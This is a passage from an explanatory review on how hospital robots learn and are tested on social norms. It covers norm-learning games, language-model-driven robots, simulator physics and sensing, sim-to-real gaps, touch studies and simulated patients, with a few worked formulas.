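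The results depended more on what the teachers were scoring. Some simulated teachers scored the long-run consequences of the robot's current behavior, but the robot treated every score as a rating of its last move. Robots that planned far ahead then reached the goal but broke many norms, while those that planned only a short way ahead broke few norms but rarely reached the goal. When the teachers scored only the last move, comparing it with what an ideal robot would have done, robots that planned far ahead learned both to reach the goal and to avoid violations. A nurse who gives a delivery two out of five could be rating the greeting or the whole visit, so the game should probably have players rate one action at a time.

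Teachers can save time by giving the robot higher-level instructions. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), teachers could say which rooms were acceptable to cross without saying how to cross each one, and the robot learned faster and performed better.

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little use demonstrations to get a similar reduction in exploration. Their program infers from an expert's behaviour which actions are obligatory or permitted in a given situation. It then always takes the obligatory ones, which leaves far fewer possibilities to explore. This works better for prescriptions, such as announcing yourself, than for prohibitions, which are hard to learn by watching.

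The group has also reconsidered how the robot should represent norms. *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023) proposes behaviour trees, in which a robot repeatedly works through a branching set of conditions and actions, checking, for example, whether a room is a patient's and whether it has announced itself. The paper describes the approach as promising but with unsolved challenges. Engineers can read such a tree to see why the robot acted as it did, although a tree large enough for a hospital might be harder to read.

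Researchers have therefore developed the parts of the method separately. Of the publications that Chi (2024) lists, several are about teaching, trust or learning algorithms, but none appears from its title to test the whole method with human teachers in a virtual ward.

A physical robot had already tried part of it in 2020. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, a Pepper robot visited ten locations of five types and guessed the type of each. An experimenter acted as its human partner and answered its questions based on earlier studies of norms. Pepper asked three random questions at each new scene, so it never learned whether watching something was permissible in a library. It also did not yet use its norms to decide what to do. A robot that first asked about the actions it was about to take would learn more of what it needed from the same number of questions.

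### Language and vision models fill in the missing parts

The restrictions in the 2020 game were sensible for the time, because a program that could recognise a patient's room from a photograph would have struggled to tell that the patient was upset or to follow a nurse explaining why. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and respond in text, have since made much of this possible.

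*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts such models in charge of a simulated household robot. The model receives the robot's camera view of the rooms, what the residents say, and the household's rules for the week. It can make the robot speak, gesture, search a room, hand things over and knock on doors. This is close to what the Brown group hoped to add to its game, although the robot still has a fixed list of commands.

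Some of the tests are set in a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and the robot receives the family's customs in writing. To check whether the models followed these instructions or relied on what they already knew about Seollal, Kim and colleagues reversed the norms in 11 episodes, for instance by having the robot serve children before elders. Seven leading models together passed 57 cases under the original norms, and they passed 56 of those under the reversed norms too. This is encouraging for giving a robot a ward's own norm base, which may also differ from what a model would expect. However, the test covers only one family's customs, and every norm in it was stated explicitly.

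The software around the model greatly affected its performance. With a minimal connection to the robot, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of episodes in three households. Clearer tools raised this to 67.0%, adding a memory that retrieved facts such as preferences and house rules raised it to 77.4%, and better instructions and labelled faces raised it to 79.5%. Without the clearer tools, the model often wrote a reply as ordinary text and never used the command that makes the robot speak. At Ms Jones's door, this robot would write a polite greeting but enter without saying it. A teacher in the Norm-Learning Game would conclude that the robot didn't know the norm and would teach it unnecessarily.

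*SocialCoAct* (2026) extends the idea to humanoid robots, whose words have to fit their movements. Its framework generates speech and movement together from the robot's own point of view. This could matter for norms about manner, because asking "May I come in?" does little good if the robot is already walking toward the bed.

A robot that can follow written norms may still be poor at learning norms from experience. In *LUDIUS*, every episode starts from a history in which the robot has always behaved correctly, whatever it did before. This makes the episodes easy to compare, but the robot's mistakes never affect later episodes in the week. In *NormGym*, newcomers do have to learn from experience, because they must work out a hidden rule from a community's reactions. Li and colleagues found that language models learned only from their own violations, not from seeing other agents violate or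 comply with norms. Training a model to predict which actions were permissible, both for itself and for others, helped somewhat.

This supports the Brown group's decision to have the robot propose actions and receive corrections. It also weakens the case for having a robot based on a language model learn norms just by following nurses around for a month.

The kinds of mistake that Malle and colleagues expected also appear in current models. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failures of the three models in *NormAct* by cause. When the instructions didn't mention the norm, the models failed to infer it in 47.3% of runs. When the instructions stated the rule, this fell to 12.5%. But failures in which a model gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to reach the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. Stating the norm seems to expose a second difficulty, weighing it against the task. The robot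 in the Brown design has explicit forces for this weighing, while the models in *NormAct* received a rule with no indication of its weight.

Zhao and colleagues also tried using a separate, much smaller model to detect norms. Given the scene and the task, it generated a short note describing the scene and which norm might apply. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. With these notes, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance more than doubled, to 50.2%, compared with 70.4% when the instructions stated the rule. For a hospital, one advantage is that a teacher could read the note before the robot acts and see whether it has misjudged the context.

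### Could a language model supply the norms?

If a language model can estimate how people expect each other to behave, a hospital might use it to produce a Starting Norm Base instead of running surveys. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* compared six language models with 320 people at estimating American norms in 555 everyday scenarios, scoring the estimates against earlier measurements. The models were clearly more accurate than the average person, and combining models with people was more accurate still. A model could draft a list in minutes that would take researchers weeks to collect.

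However, a robot needs the norms of a particular ward, while models estimate well only the views of a whole country. Where the patients come from also matters. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western cultures. Moral values are more general than norms about doors, but a hospital with patients from many countries should be wary of a draft from a model alone.

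Retrieving norms from a large database barely helped the models in *NormAct*, so a lack of general norm knowledge was also not what held them back. A language model may be more useful for writing a first draft of the norms, which the staff and patients then correct. The hospital would keep the corrected norms in an explicit norm base outside the model. If the robot upset someone, a nurse could look up the norm it had followed and change it, which nobody can do with knowledge spread through a model's billions of numerical settings.

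A more basic objection applies whether the norms come from people or from a model. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, argue that norms can be biased or outdated, or serve a majority at a minority's expense, and that a robot that follows such norms will help to perpetuate them. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), which presents a system that learns norms from ordinary sentences, raises the same worry about outdated gender standards and racial stereotypes. For example, staff on a ward might habitually address the relatives of patients with dementia instead of the patients themselves, and a robot taught by those staff would learn to do the same.

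Malle and colleagues suggest that a robot that points out contradictions between its teachers may prompt them to reconsider their norms. But this works only where the teachers disagree. If everyone on the ward talks over the same patients, their corrections will be consistent, and the robot will have no contradictions to point out. The hospital would need to include some of those patients, or people who can speak for them, among the teachers.

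## What does the simulator compute, and what does it leave out about the robot?

Several programs run the virtual robot at Ms Jones's door. Some choose what it does, and others calculate how its body moves and draw the result for the person in the headset. All of them simplify, so a robot may behave well in the simulator only because of a simplification that won't hold on the ward.

### One simulated second

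*Virtual Reality Platform to Develop and Test Applications on Human-Robot Social Interaction* (Bottega, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical platform, built in Unity so that researchers could work on social robots without owning one. The virtual robot has a mechanical face that can show expressions, and a torso with two arms. It can look at a participant and pick up objects, but it can't move around because its base is fixed.

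Before simulating any movement, Unity loads a file that describes the robot, usually in the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF). The file lists the robot's rigid parts, with their shapes and masses, and the joints that connect them. It describes the robot as designed, so a defect in the physical robot, such as a loose neck joint, won't appear in the virtual one unless somebody adds it.

When a participant says "Look at me", one of the platform's voice commands, the programs that respond run outside Unity, in the Robot Operating System (ROS). Despite its name, ROS is a set of tools and libraries that lets separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. One node can turn the speech into text, another can find the face in the robot's camera image, and a third can calculate how far the neck and eyes should turn. ROS sends the result to Unity over an ordinary network connection. Engineers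 like this arrangement because much of the control software can later run a physical robot. *ERUPT* (2025), a toolkit for planning robot movements in a headset, lets the user check a path in the virtual scene and then have the physical robot carry it out.

The physics engine then moves the robot's body in small steps of time. Unity's default step, Δt, is 0.02 seconds, or 50 steps a second. In each step, the engine updates the speed v and position x of a body of mass m under a force F, roughly as follows:

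v_new = v + (F / m) × Δt

x_new = x + v_new × Δt

A 50-kilogram robot that travels at 1 metre per second and brakes with a force of 50 newtons loses 0.02 metres per second in each step. It stops after 50 steps, having travelled 49 centimetres. The exact distance is 50 centimetres, so calculating in steps introduces an error of only 1 centimetre here.

Contacts are harder to calculate. After each step, the engine checks whether any bodies overlap, then calculates the forces that would push them apart and the friction between them. Engines differ in how they do this. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Collins and colleagues in which one engine placed objects with almost three times the error of another, although both ran in the same simulation platform.

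Virtual cameras draw the scene from the robot's position and send the pictures back to ROS. Bottega and colleagues put the camera in the robot's nose and show its picture on a virtual screen beside the robot, so the participant can see what is in view. The headset needs its own pictures, drawn from the position of the wearer's head. A Meta Quest 3 redraws the scene about 90 times a second, so some pictures fall between two physics steps, and the engine has to estimate the robot's position at that moment.

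### Other platforms, and what engineers use in 2026

In *VRGym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2019) used Unreal Engine 4 instead of Unity, with their own link to ROS. They put more effort into representing the participant's body, using a depth camera to track it so that a virtual figure could copy its movements. In a trial of social behaviour with ten participants, a virtual Baxter robot waved back at them and offered a handshake.

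*HAVEN* (Cleaver, Tang and colleagues, 2020) uses scripts inside Unity, rather than ROS, to steer a virtual TurtleBot2, a small wheeled robot, down a corridor where it has to pass a person. This was useful during the pandemic because participants could download the whole study and run it at home on an ordinary screen, with headsets planned for later. Cleaver and colleagues concede that HAVEN is less realistic than software made for robotics. A team that wanted a physical robot to behave the same way would probably have to rewrite its control program.

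The basic chain has changed little since then, although the versions are newer. *VirTooS* (Drudi, Pichierri and colleagues, 2026) connects Unity 6 to ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, using Unity's tools for importing URDF files and exchanging ROS messages. Gazebo, a popular robotics simulator, computes how the robots move, while Unity draws the building and produces the laser readings that the robots use to avoid obstacles. Scripts convert directions between the two programs because they use different axes for up.

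NVIDIA's Isaac Sim is the other common choice, particularly for training robots to move among people. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) uses it for training and test scenes that include a hospital. Researchers who put a participant in a headset still seem to prefer Unity, while those who need thousands of runs without a participant often choose Isaac Sim. A hospital that wants both kinds of test might need two versions of its virtual ward, and would have to check that the robot behaves the same way in each.

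### What the engine measures and what people have to judge

An engine can record how far the robot stopped from the bed, how fast it approached, whether it touched anything, and how long it waited after speaking. These figures are exact for virtual objects because the engine calculates their positions. Measurements involving participants depend on the accuracy of the headset's tracking, which is usually good enough for a norm about distance.

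None of these figures shows whether the robot was rude. Suppose it stopped 90 centimetres from Ms Jones's pillow and pointed at her with its arm. The log would contain the distance and every joint angle, but a tester would still need a rule, such as "stay at least 1.2 metres away unless invited", or a person's opinion.

In *A Technical User Study on an Authoring Tool*, Helgert, Eimler and Gross describe software that lets researchers set up headset studies with virtual copies of two commercial robots, Pepper and Temi, and automatically records the distance between robot and participant. In a trial of the software, nine computer scientists had to build a study of how close a robot should come, in which Pepper announces that it is about to move and approaches until the participant presses a key. This design combines the participant's judgement of when Pepper is close enough with the engine's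 measurement of that distance in centimetres.

A ward could turn many such key presses into a rule and check thousands of simulated deliveries against it without asking anyone again. This works well for distance and waiting time, but less well for gestures. People may agree that a gesture was rude without being able to say which part of the movement was rude, and a rule about the angle of the elbow would probably not capture what they objected to.

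Software that reads faces may not be able to replace human raters. Bottega and colleagues tested one such program on their virtual characters. It recognised joy, sadness, surprise, anger and a neutral face very well, but did poorly on disgust and fear, and a tester would particularly want to detect fear in a patient whose robot has just come in unannounced. The test faces were also computer models with set expressions, which should be easier to read than a real face half covered by a headset.

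### Seeing

The easiest way to tell a virtual robot where people are is to give it their positions from the simulator, which stores the position of everything in the scene. A physical robot has to work them out from its sensors. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) compares the two approaches in a virtual household. Errors stayed below 25 centimetres when the system used its own perception software, and at about 15 centimetres when it received the simulator's data. Some error remained even with that data, partly because it doesn't include which way the characters are facing, which a robot would need to know to address people from the front.

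In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) ran an object-search program on Spot, a four-legged robot, in an ordinary university building. The program estimates which kind of room an object is likely to be in and uses that estimate to guide the search. Spot found its target in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%), compared with a success rate of 53.9% reported for the program in simulation.

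In two of the failed trials, an operator had to stop Spot as it tried to walk through glass that its sensors had not detected. In five others, it entered an area that the researchers had declared off limits. Leaving out these seven trials raises the success rate to 50.8%. On a ward, the same failures would break norms about staying out of other patients' rooms and not bumping into things. Entering the off-limits area is arguably a mapping problem rather than a sensing problem, because someone has to mark on the robot's map the places in a real building where nobody wants it to go.

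The gap of 8.4 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of physical sensors alone, because the setting and the targets also changed. The simulated tests used six large or medium-sized targets in homes. Spot searched a university for 11 targets, including small objects such as a whiteboard marker, which it never found.

Spot's movement also blurred its camera images, and the program missed objects as prominent as wheelie bins, so the researchers had to lower its confidence threshold for detecting objects. A lower threshold lets a robot find more bins but may also make it mistake other things for bins. Wrong identifications caused 15 of the 36 failures. For a robot carrying medication, mistaking a visitor for the patient would be more serious than failing to find the patient.

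Testers can deliberately make virtual sensors less accurate. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) describes a simulator that adds small random errors to the robot's laser readings and replaces some of them with the maximum distance, as if the beam had hit nothing. Glass can have a similar effect, but it affects a whole patch of readings at once, so scattered errors may not prepare a robot for it. Other researchers try to make the simulated images more lifelike. *SONG* (2026) presents a photorealistic platform for robots that move among people, and warns that when a robot detects people first and plans afterwards, detection mistakes carry over into the plan.

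Programs sometimes transfer well from simulation to a physical robot. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) reports training a robot entirely in simulation and then running it without further tuning in a crowded lobby, where it avoided people, moved left to give an oncoming pedestrian room, and returned to its starting point. These were demonstrations, without a count of successes and failures, but they suggest that norms about keeping out of people's way may transfer better than norms that require the robot to recognise a particular person or object.

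### Moving

A virtual arm can move to the commanded angle exactly on time, but physical motors respond a little late and slightly differently each time. Wong and colleagues cite an experiment by Kataoka and colleagues on a robot that assembled objects. The physical robot succeeded in 50% of attempts when the simulator included noise and more realistic timing of movements, and never succeeded when it didn't. A robot that hands Ms Jones a cup needs similar precision to avoid overshooting and poking her.

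Simulators can also make collisions less of a hindrance than they are in reality. In some, a robot that runs into a wall slides along it instead of stopping, and robots in training learn to use this as a shortcut. Kadian and colleagues found that simulated results predicted physical ones much better after they adjusted how the simulator handled collisions. A robot that learned to slide along walls might scrape along a bed or a row of seated relatives, and the fault would be hard to see in its scores because it would still arrive on time.

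Friction determines whether the robot can stop where it means to. If its wheels brake as hard as the floor allows, its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how well the wheels grip. At 1 metre per second, a robot with a μ of 0.6 on a dry floor stops in about 8.5 centimetres. If mopping lowers μ to 0.2, it needs about 25 centimetres. (Both values of μ are invented.) A robot that planned to wait at the threshold would then end up inside the room. A tester can run the scene with several values of μ, provided someone has thought of the mop.

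The floor can also stop a robot. When Chua and colleagues tried their program on a TurtleBot 4, the robot moved easily through the building's vinyl-floored areas, but carpet and small changes in floor level stopped it. Spot handled both, but its longer body made it hard to get through tight passages between desks. A robot that gets stuck on the metal strip in a doorway breaks the norm against blocking the way, even if it asked politely before entering.

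Physical robots also make noise when they move. A virtual robot is silent unless a designer adds sound, so a test of the norm "be quiet" may cover only its voice. The designer should record the physical robot's motors and play the recording at the right volume. If neither the robot nor its motors are available yet, the tester can try several volumes to find out how much motor noise patients will accept at night.

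### Hearing and answering

A participant in a headset usually speaks into a microphone a few centimetres from their mouth, in a quiet laboratory. On a ward, the robot has to pick out a weak voice from across the room while a television is on. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) compared four speech recognition programs on eight collections of recordings. It measured their word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words actually spoken. The rate ranged from about 3% to 9% on one large collection of sentences read aloud, and from about 33% to 58% on noisy recordings of people with dementia and a comparison group speaking freely.

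Part of that difference arises because three of the four programs had trained on the first collection, but the second is closer to what a hospital robot will hear. The programs also had trouble with very short utterances. On recordings of children with a cleft lip and palate, which included single words and syllables, all four had error rates above 100% because they produced words that nobody had said. A patient at the door may well answer with a single word. If the robot asks "May I come in?" and mishears a mumbled "no" as something longer and friendlier, it breaks the norm of waiting for permission but logs that it complied.

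Better equipment can help. Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces*, took robots to the 2025 World Expo in Osaka with an inexpensive set of four microphones and software that separates and cleans up speakers' voices. An android called ERICA talked with two seated visitors at a time, and could ask a woman, for example, what she thought of something her mother had said. The demonstration suggests that noise alone need not prevent a robot from holding a conversation, although the microphones stood between the two visitors, probably much closer than a robot in a doorway would be to a patient in bed. A patient's weak or slurred speech may remain the harder problem.

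The Expo robots had other problems that a simulator can easily leave out. One had microphones on its head and a loudspeaker in its base that played a remote operator's voice, so the researchers had to filter that voice out of the microphone input. They had chosen this loudspeaker because it was louder than the robot's own. Volume also matters on a ward, where the robot should be both audible and quiet. The researchers' camera software often mistook the robots for people until they retrained it. A delivery robot with that fault might stop in the corridor to greet another robot as if it were a person.

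The robot also takes time to reply. *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025) measured an average delay of 1.35 seconds and a maximum of 4.88 seconds for a robot that used a language model. People hesitated or talked over the robot. The language model accounted for only 0.76 seconds of the average, so a faster model would not remove the whole delay. If a robot rolling at half a metre per second took equally long to react to the word "stop", it would travel another 68 centimetres on average and 2.4 metres at worst.

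The simulator includes this delay if the virtual robot uses the same language model and connection as the physical one. If the virtual robot instead plays recorded sentences, or a hidden operator presses a button, it may answer faster than any physical robot could. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that most people wanted to use the fastest of the virtual characters they had talked to, and rejected the slowest. A tester who leaves out the delay is therefore likely to overestimate how much patients will like the robot.

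### Batteries and networks

HAVEN has an optional simulated battery, which drains as the robot travels. In one mode, the robot checks before each trip whether it will have enough charge to return to base afterwards. In the other, it checks continuously and abandons its trip as soon as it has only enough charge to get back. On a ward, a robot in the second mode could leave while Ms Jones is asking a question. A robot in the first mode would be more polite, but a physical one could still run short of charge, because it also uses power while standing still and talking, which HAVEN's battery doesn't count.

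Network faults are just as easy to leave out, because the simulator and the control software often run on the same computer or on two side by side. Spot sent its camera images over Wi-Fi to a separate computer, which recognised objects and sent back directions. A hospital robot that works this way may lose its connection in a lift, and people will expect it to get out when the doors open. Testers can imitate the fault by interrupting the messages between ROS and Unity at awkward moments. They should probably do this even if the hospital's network is good, since a single lost connection could leave someone trapped behind the robot.

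Putting a physical robot into the virtual ward can close some of these gaps. In *Mobile Delivery Robots* (2020), Liu, Novotny and colleagues give each physical robot a double in Unity that copies its movements. The double scans the virtual scene with a virtual laser and sends the readings to the physical robot, which then steers around the virtual obstacles. Drudi and colleagues did the same with a wheeled robot in 2026. The motors, wheels, battery and Wi-Fi are real in this setup, but any patients can remain virtual, so nobody gets hurt. The robot's sensing is still partly artificial. In the 2026 experiments, a system of cameras around the laboratory gave the robot its exact position, and hospital corridors don't have such a system.

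### Touch

When a virtual robot takes a participant's hand, the engine can calculate the force between the two virtual hands, but nothing applies that force to the participant. If the participant pushes against the robot's chest, the software can stop the virtual hand at the surface, but the real hand keeps moving. Testers therefore need extra equipment to study norms about touch, and the equipment they use determines which of those norms they can study.

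Vibrating gloves are the simplest addition. Crowder, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human–Robot Interaction*, used gloves with a small motor on each finger and one on the palm, which buzz when the hand meets a virtual Reachy robot. Participants had to get the robot's attention, move it out of their way, or thank it for baking a cake. The software treats each hand as a set of spheres and checks, for every picture it draws, whether any sphere has reached the robot's surface:

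contact = yes, if the distance from the sphere's centre to the surface is less than the sphere's radius

The simulator records only whether contact occurs, not its force, so a light hand on the shoulder and a hard grip could produce the same entry. The headset also tracks hands only about 30 times a second. A hand moving at 3 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between readings, so the system may miss part of a quick slap. After the first study, people had to label the gestures. The researchers later trained programs to distinguish eight gestures by their pattern of contact, but these programs can't determine whether a tap was welcome.

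A buzz signals to participants that they have touched something, but it doesn't resist their movement. In *Exploring Immersive Social-Physical Interaction with Virtual Characters through Coordinated Robotic Encountered-Type Contact*, Godden, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) provide that resistance with a physical robot arm that the participant can't see. The arm holds a baton, a silicone fist or a silicone open hand where the participant sees a virtual character's baton or hand. The participant therefore feels a solid object when reaching out to take the baton, bump the fist or give a high five.

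This works only if the virtual and physical worlds line up. Godden and colleagues measured an average error of about 5 millimetres in position and 29 milliseconds in timing, both too small for people to notice. But the timing varied a good deal, so the error must have been larger for some contacts. The computer controlling the arm updates it about 1,000 times a second, much faster than the headset redraws the scene, because a stiff arm can push too hard in the time it takes to draw one frame. The system counted a handover as complete when the force passed 7.5 newtons, and a fist bump or high five when it passed 15 newtons. The team chose these thresholds by trying the gestures on themselves.

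In their study, 54 people each performed one of the gestures three times, once with no physical contact, once with a stationary prop and once with a prop that moved to meet their hand. On a seven-point scale, their sense of presence was 0.72 points higher with the stationary prop than with no contact, and 0.89 points higher with the moving prop than with no contact. Most of the benefit came from having something to touch. Contact didn't clearly make people more or less comfortable, and it didn't make high fives feel significantly more realistic.

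A hospital could use a similar arm to test how its robot should hand over a cup. But the arm brings back some of the danger the simulator was supposed to remove. Godden and colleagues had the arm stop if the participant's head or body entered its space, and kept an operator ready with an emergency stop. Participants also reached towards the prop themselves. Simulating a robot that reaches for a patient would require moving the arm towards someone who can't see it, which is harder to make safe.

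*XR³* (Wang, Belardinelli and Gienger, 2026) avoids this problem by using a person's hand instead. The operator sits opposite the participant, and both wear headsets that share one set of coordinates. The participant sees only a virtual room and a robot. The operator sees the real room through the headset's cameras, with the robot drawn over their own body, so they can see where the participant's hand is and touch it safely.

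The robot's arms have different proportions from a person's, so the software calculates joint angles that bring the robot's palm, thumb and index fingertip to where the operator's are. It doesn't match the other fingertips because the robot's hand is much larger, and forcing all of them into place made the contact less stable. The operator can wear 3D-printed covers that give their fingertips the shape of the robot's. They press a foot pedal to play the robot's recorded sentences. In the first study, the robot introduces itself as a nurse or a companion, taps the participant's hand, and draws a shape on the palm for them to guess.

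With this arrangement, a hospital could find out whether patients mind a robot touching them without asking first, or whether they prefer a tap on the hand to one on the shoulder. It couldn't find out whether its own robot would touch them gently enough, because a human operator does the touching, with a warm, soft hand, and notices immediately when someone flinches. The system records when the hands meet but not how hard they press, so the engineers have no measured force to copy. Testing gentleness would require force sensors under the fingertip covers and, eventually, the robot's own hand.

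## Who plays the people in the test?

Entering a room unannounced is rude only if someone is inside, so a test of this norm needs a patient in the virtual bed. The patient can be a figure whose movements follow a few equations, a scripted figure, a language model that answers as a patient might, or a real person in a headset. A robot can do well with one of these and badly with another.

### Pedestrians made of forces

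Many simulators move their pedestrians with the Social Force Model, which treats a person as a particle. A goal attracts the person, while walls and other people repel them. Gao and Huang (2022), in *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, give the change in pedestrian i's velocity as a sum of these forces:

dv_i/dt = f_goal + f_obstacles + Σ_j f_ij

The last term adds up the repulsion from every other agent j, which may include the robot. In a common version, the repulsion fades exponentially with distance:

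f_ij = A × exp(−d / B)

Here d is the gap between the two agents, A sets the strength of the repulsion, and B sets how quickly it fades with distance. Suppose A is 2 metres per second squared and B is 0.3 metres (both invented). The repulsion then accelerates the person at only 0.01 metres per second squared when the robot is 1.5 metres away, and at 0.74 when it is 30 centimetres away. The simulated person hardly reacts until the robot is close, and then swerves. A real visitor would probably see the robot from the far end of the corridor and choose a side to pass on.

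Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA) relies on prediction instead. Each agent projects the others' present speed and direction a few seconds ahead. If a collision is coming, the agent calculates u, the smallest change in the pair's relative velocity that would prevent it. Both agents follow the same rule, so each makes half the change:

change in each agent's velocity ≥ u / 2, in the direction of u

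Two simulated people can therefore pass each other smoothly without communicating. This stops working when one of them is a robot that doesn't do its half of the avoiding.

Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets a simulated visitor 50 centimetres wide, head on, in the middle of a corridor. Their centres must be at least 55 centimetres apart sideways when they pass. If both give way, each moves over by 27.5 centimetres. Now suppose the robot keeps going straight. The visitor starts to move over by 27.5 centimetres, but at the next calculation a collision is still coming. The visitor takes on half of the remaining distance, then half of what is left after that, and so on:

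27.5 + 13.75 + 6.9 + 3.4 + … = 55 centimetres

(This is a simplification, because ORCA works with velocities rather than distances.) The program recalculates several times a second, so the visitor normally gets out of the way in time. The log shows no collision and the same clearance as when both gave way. The rude robot even scores better on path efficiency (the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled) because it never left the straight line.

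On a ward, the visitor might be on crutches or looking at a phone. Gao and Huang object that ORCA assumes every agent is fully aware of its surroundings and of the others' positions and velocities, which isn't true of any real person or robot. They also criticise simulators for making everyone alike, often with the same personal space. The usual figures for personal space come from the anthropologist Edward Hall, whose subjects were mostly healthy business professionals from the north-eastern United States. A patient who has just had hip surgery may want more room than Hall's subjects did.

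A tester can easily catch a robot that always leaves others to give way by recording how far each party moves. If the visitor makes the whole detour every time, the robot isn't sharing the corridor. The tester can also add people who give way late or not at all, such as a porter pushing a bed. A more drastic option is to make the simulated pedestrians ignore the robot, so that only the robot's movements can prevent a collision. But people who walk straight at the robot are no more realistic than people who always step aside, and a robot that trains among them may learn to wait against the wall until the corridor is empty.

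Some norms can't be tested if everyone in the simulator walks alone. An extended version of the Social Force Model adds forces that hold a group together, keep its members from bumping into each other and turn them towards the group's centre. A tester can then check whether the robot cuts between relatives talking outside a room.

Another option is to replay the recorded paths of real people, as the simulator SocNavBench does. The paths are realistic, but the people in them can't react to the robot. The two collections SocNavBench uses cover about 1,500 pedestrians, all filmed outdoors from above, so they may also be a poor guide to how people move on a ward.

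Better paths would still not be enough for norms that depend on what people are doing. Gao and Huang give the example of a robot that moves smoothly into a full lift before anyone has got out. It may touch nobody and look natural as it moves. Karwowski, Szynkiewicz and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz (2024), in *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, found three robot navigation methods that deal with standing in line, and none that deal with lift etiquette or yielding the way. The simulators may be part of the reason, since nine of the 12 that Karwowski and colleagues compared had people who could only walk to a destination.

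### Scripts and the "Oz of Wizard"

Besides walking, a scripted Ms Jones can look up when the robot speaks, wait two seconds and say "Come in". The script needs some flexibility, because a realistically simulated robot takes a slightly different time to arrive in each run. If she holds out her hand for the medication after exactly 12 seconds and the robot arrives after 14, the handover fails through no fault of the robot. Karwowski and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that a simulator can give its simulated people new goals during a run, so that Ms Jones reaches out when the robot is there.

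Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati named this kind of test in *The Oz of Wizard* (2009). An "Oz of Wizard" study tests the robot's real behaviour on simulated people, whereas in a Wizard of Oz study a hidden operator fakes the robot's abilities. One of their examples is a robot hand that has to shake hands reliably. Testing it might take thousands of handshakes with hands of every size, and an early version could break somebody's fingers.

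Steinfeld and colleagues accept simplified models of people when real participants would be at high risk or impractical to recruit and a precise model of human behaviour is also hard to get. They also accept them for early versions that researchers will later test more carefully. They argue that assuming people behave simply is no riskier than assuming, as Wizard of Oz studies do, that engineers will one day build what the operator is faking. They may be right, but while a hidden operator can make a robot seem more capable than it will be, the risk with an easy-going simulated patient is that the robot seems more polite than it is.

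A script is a good way to test whether the robot notices and obeys. Ms Jones can say "no", say nothing, or be asleep, and the tester can check that the robot stays outside each time. But if the script has her say "Come in" whenever the robot speaks, the tester won't learn from any number of runs that she hates being woken up to say it.

The number of scripted people also matters. Steinfeld and colleagues describe a robot that learned the meanings of "I" and "you" by listening to two students playing catch. It couldn't learn them from one person talking to it, because "you" then always meant the robot. A virtual ward with a single patient could hide a similar problem. If that patient is Ms Jones, a robot that calls everybody Ms Jones would always get the name right.

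Scripted people also tend to stay the same, whereas real people change as they get to know a robot. Spaulding, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelong Personalization via Gaussian Process Modeling for Long-Term HRI*, used simulated students to test a tutoring robot's program for estimating which words a child knows. The program had done well in their earlier work, where the students' knowledge was fixed. When the researchers let the robot's lessons change what the students knew, its estimates became substantially worse. They then had the program discard out-of-date observations, which restored the lost accuracy, and the simulated students learned about 50% more words.

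They could fix the fault only because they had first made the students more realistic. A patient's tolerance for a robot probably changes too. Ms Jones may enjoy a cheerful greeting on Monday and be tired of it by Friday, and a script that restarts for every delivery won't show this. Spaulding and colleagues nonetheless want researchers to report simulation results routinely before starting in-person studies, partly because long studies with real children are hard to run.

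### Language models as patients

A simulated person run by a language model can give the robot unscripted answers, ask what it wants, or change the subject. It can do this thousands of times, and the test's designer can prompt it to act like an 80-year-old in a bad mood. Its value for testing norms depends on whether it reacts to the robot as people do.

Language models' skill at estimating everyday norms doesn't show that they can play the patients in the test. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5's ratings accounted for 89% of the variation in people's average ratings. But an average hides disagreement, and the patients who disagree with the majority are the most likely to complain.

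*InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the range of answers that people and language models give about how a companion robot should behave. The researchers wrote 210 short descriptions of situations at home and asked 100 people, in Chinese, what the robot should do. If its owner is upset but busy working, for example, the robot might offer comfort or stay quietly nearby. Seven language models answered the same questions, each in 16 different personalities. People made an average of 4.68 different first choices per scenario, while the models' averages ranged from 2.06 to 3.46. The researchers compared equal numbers of answers, so the difference wasn't due to sample size.

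The models also chose quiet behaviour more often than people did. Staying near the person without interacting made up 15.4% of people's choices and 17.9% to 32.6% of the models'. A robot tuned to match the models' choices could interact too little.

Xu and colleagues also checked how well the models could predict individual people:

| Method | Matches the person's first choice | Picks an action the person called inappropriate |
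|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.3% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, most common answer across personalities | 41.0% | 11.7% |

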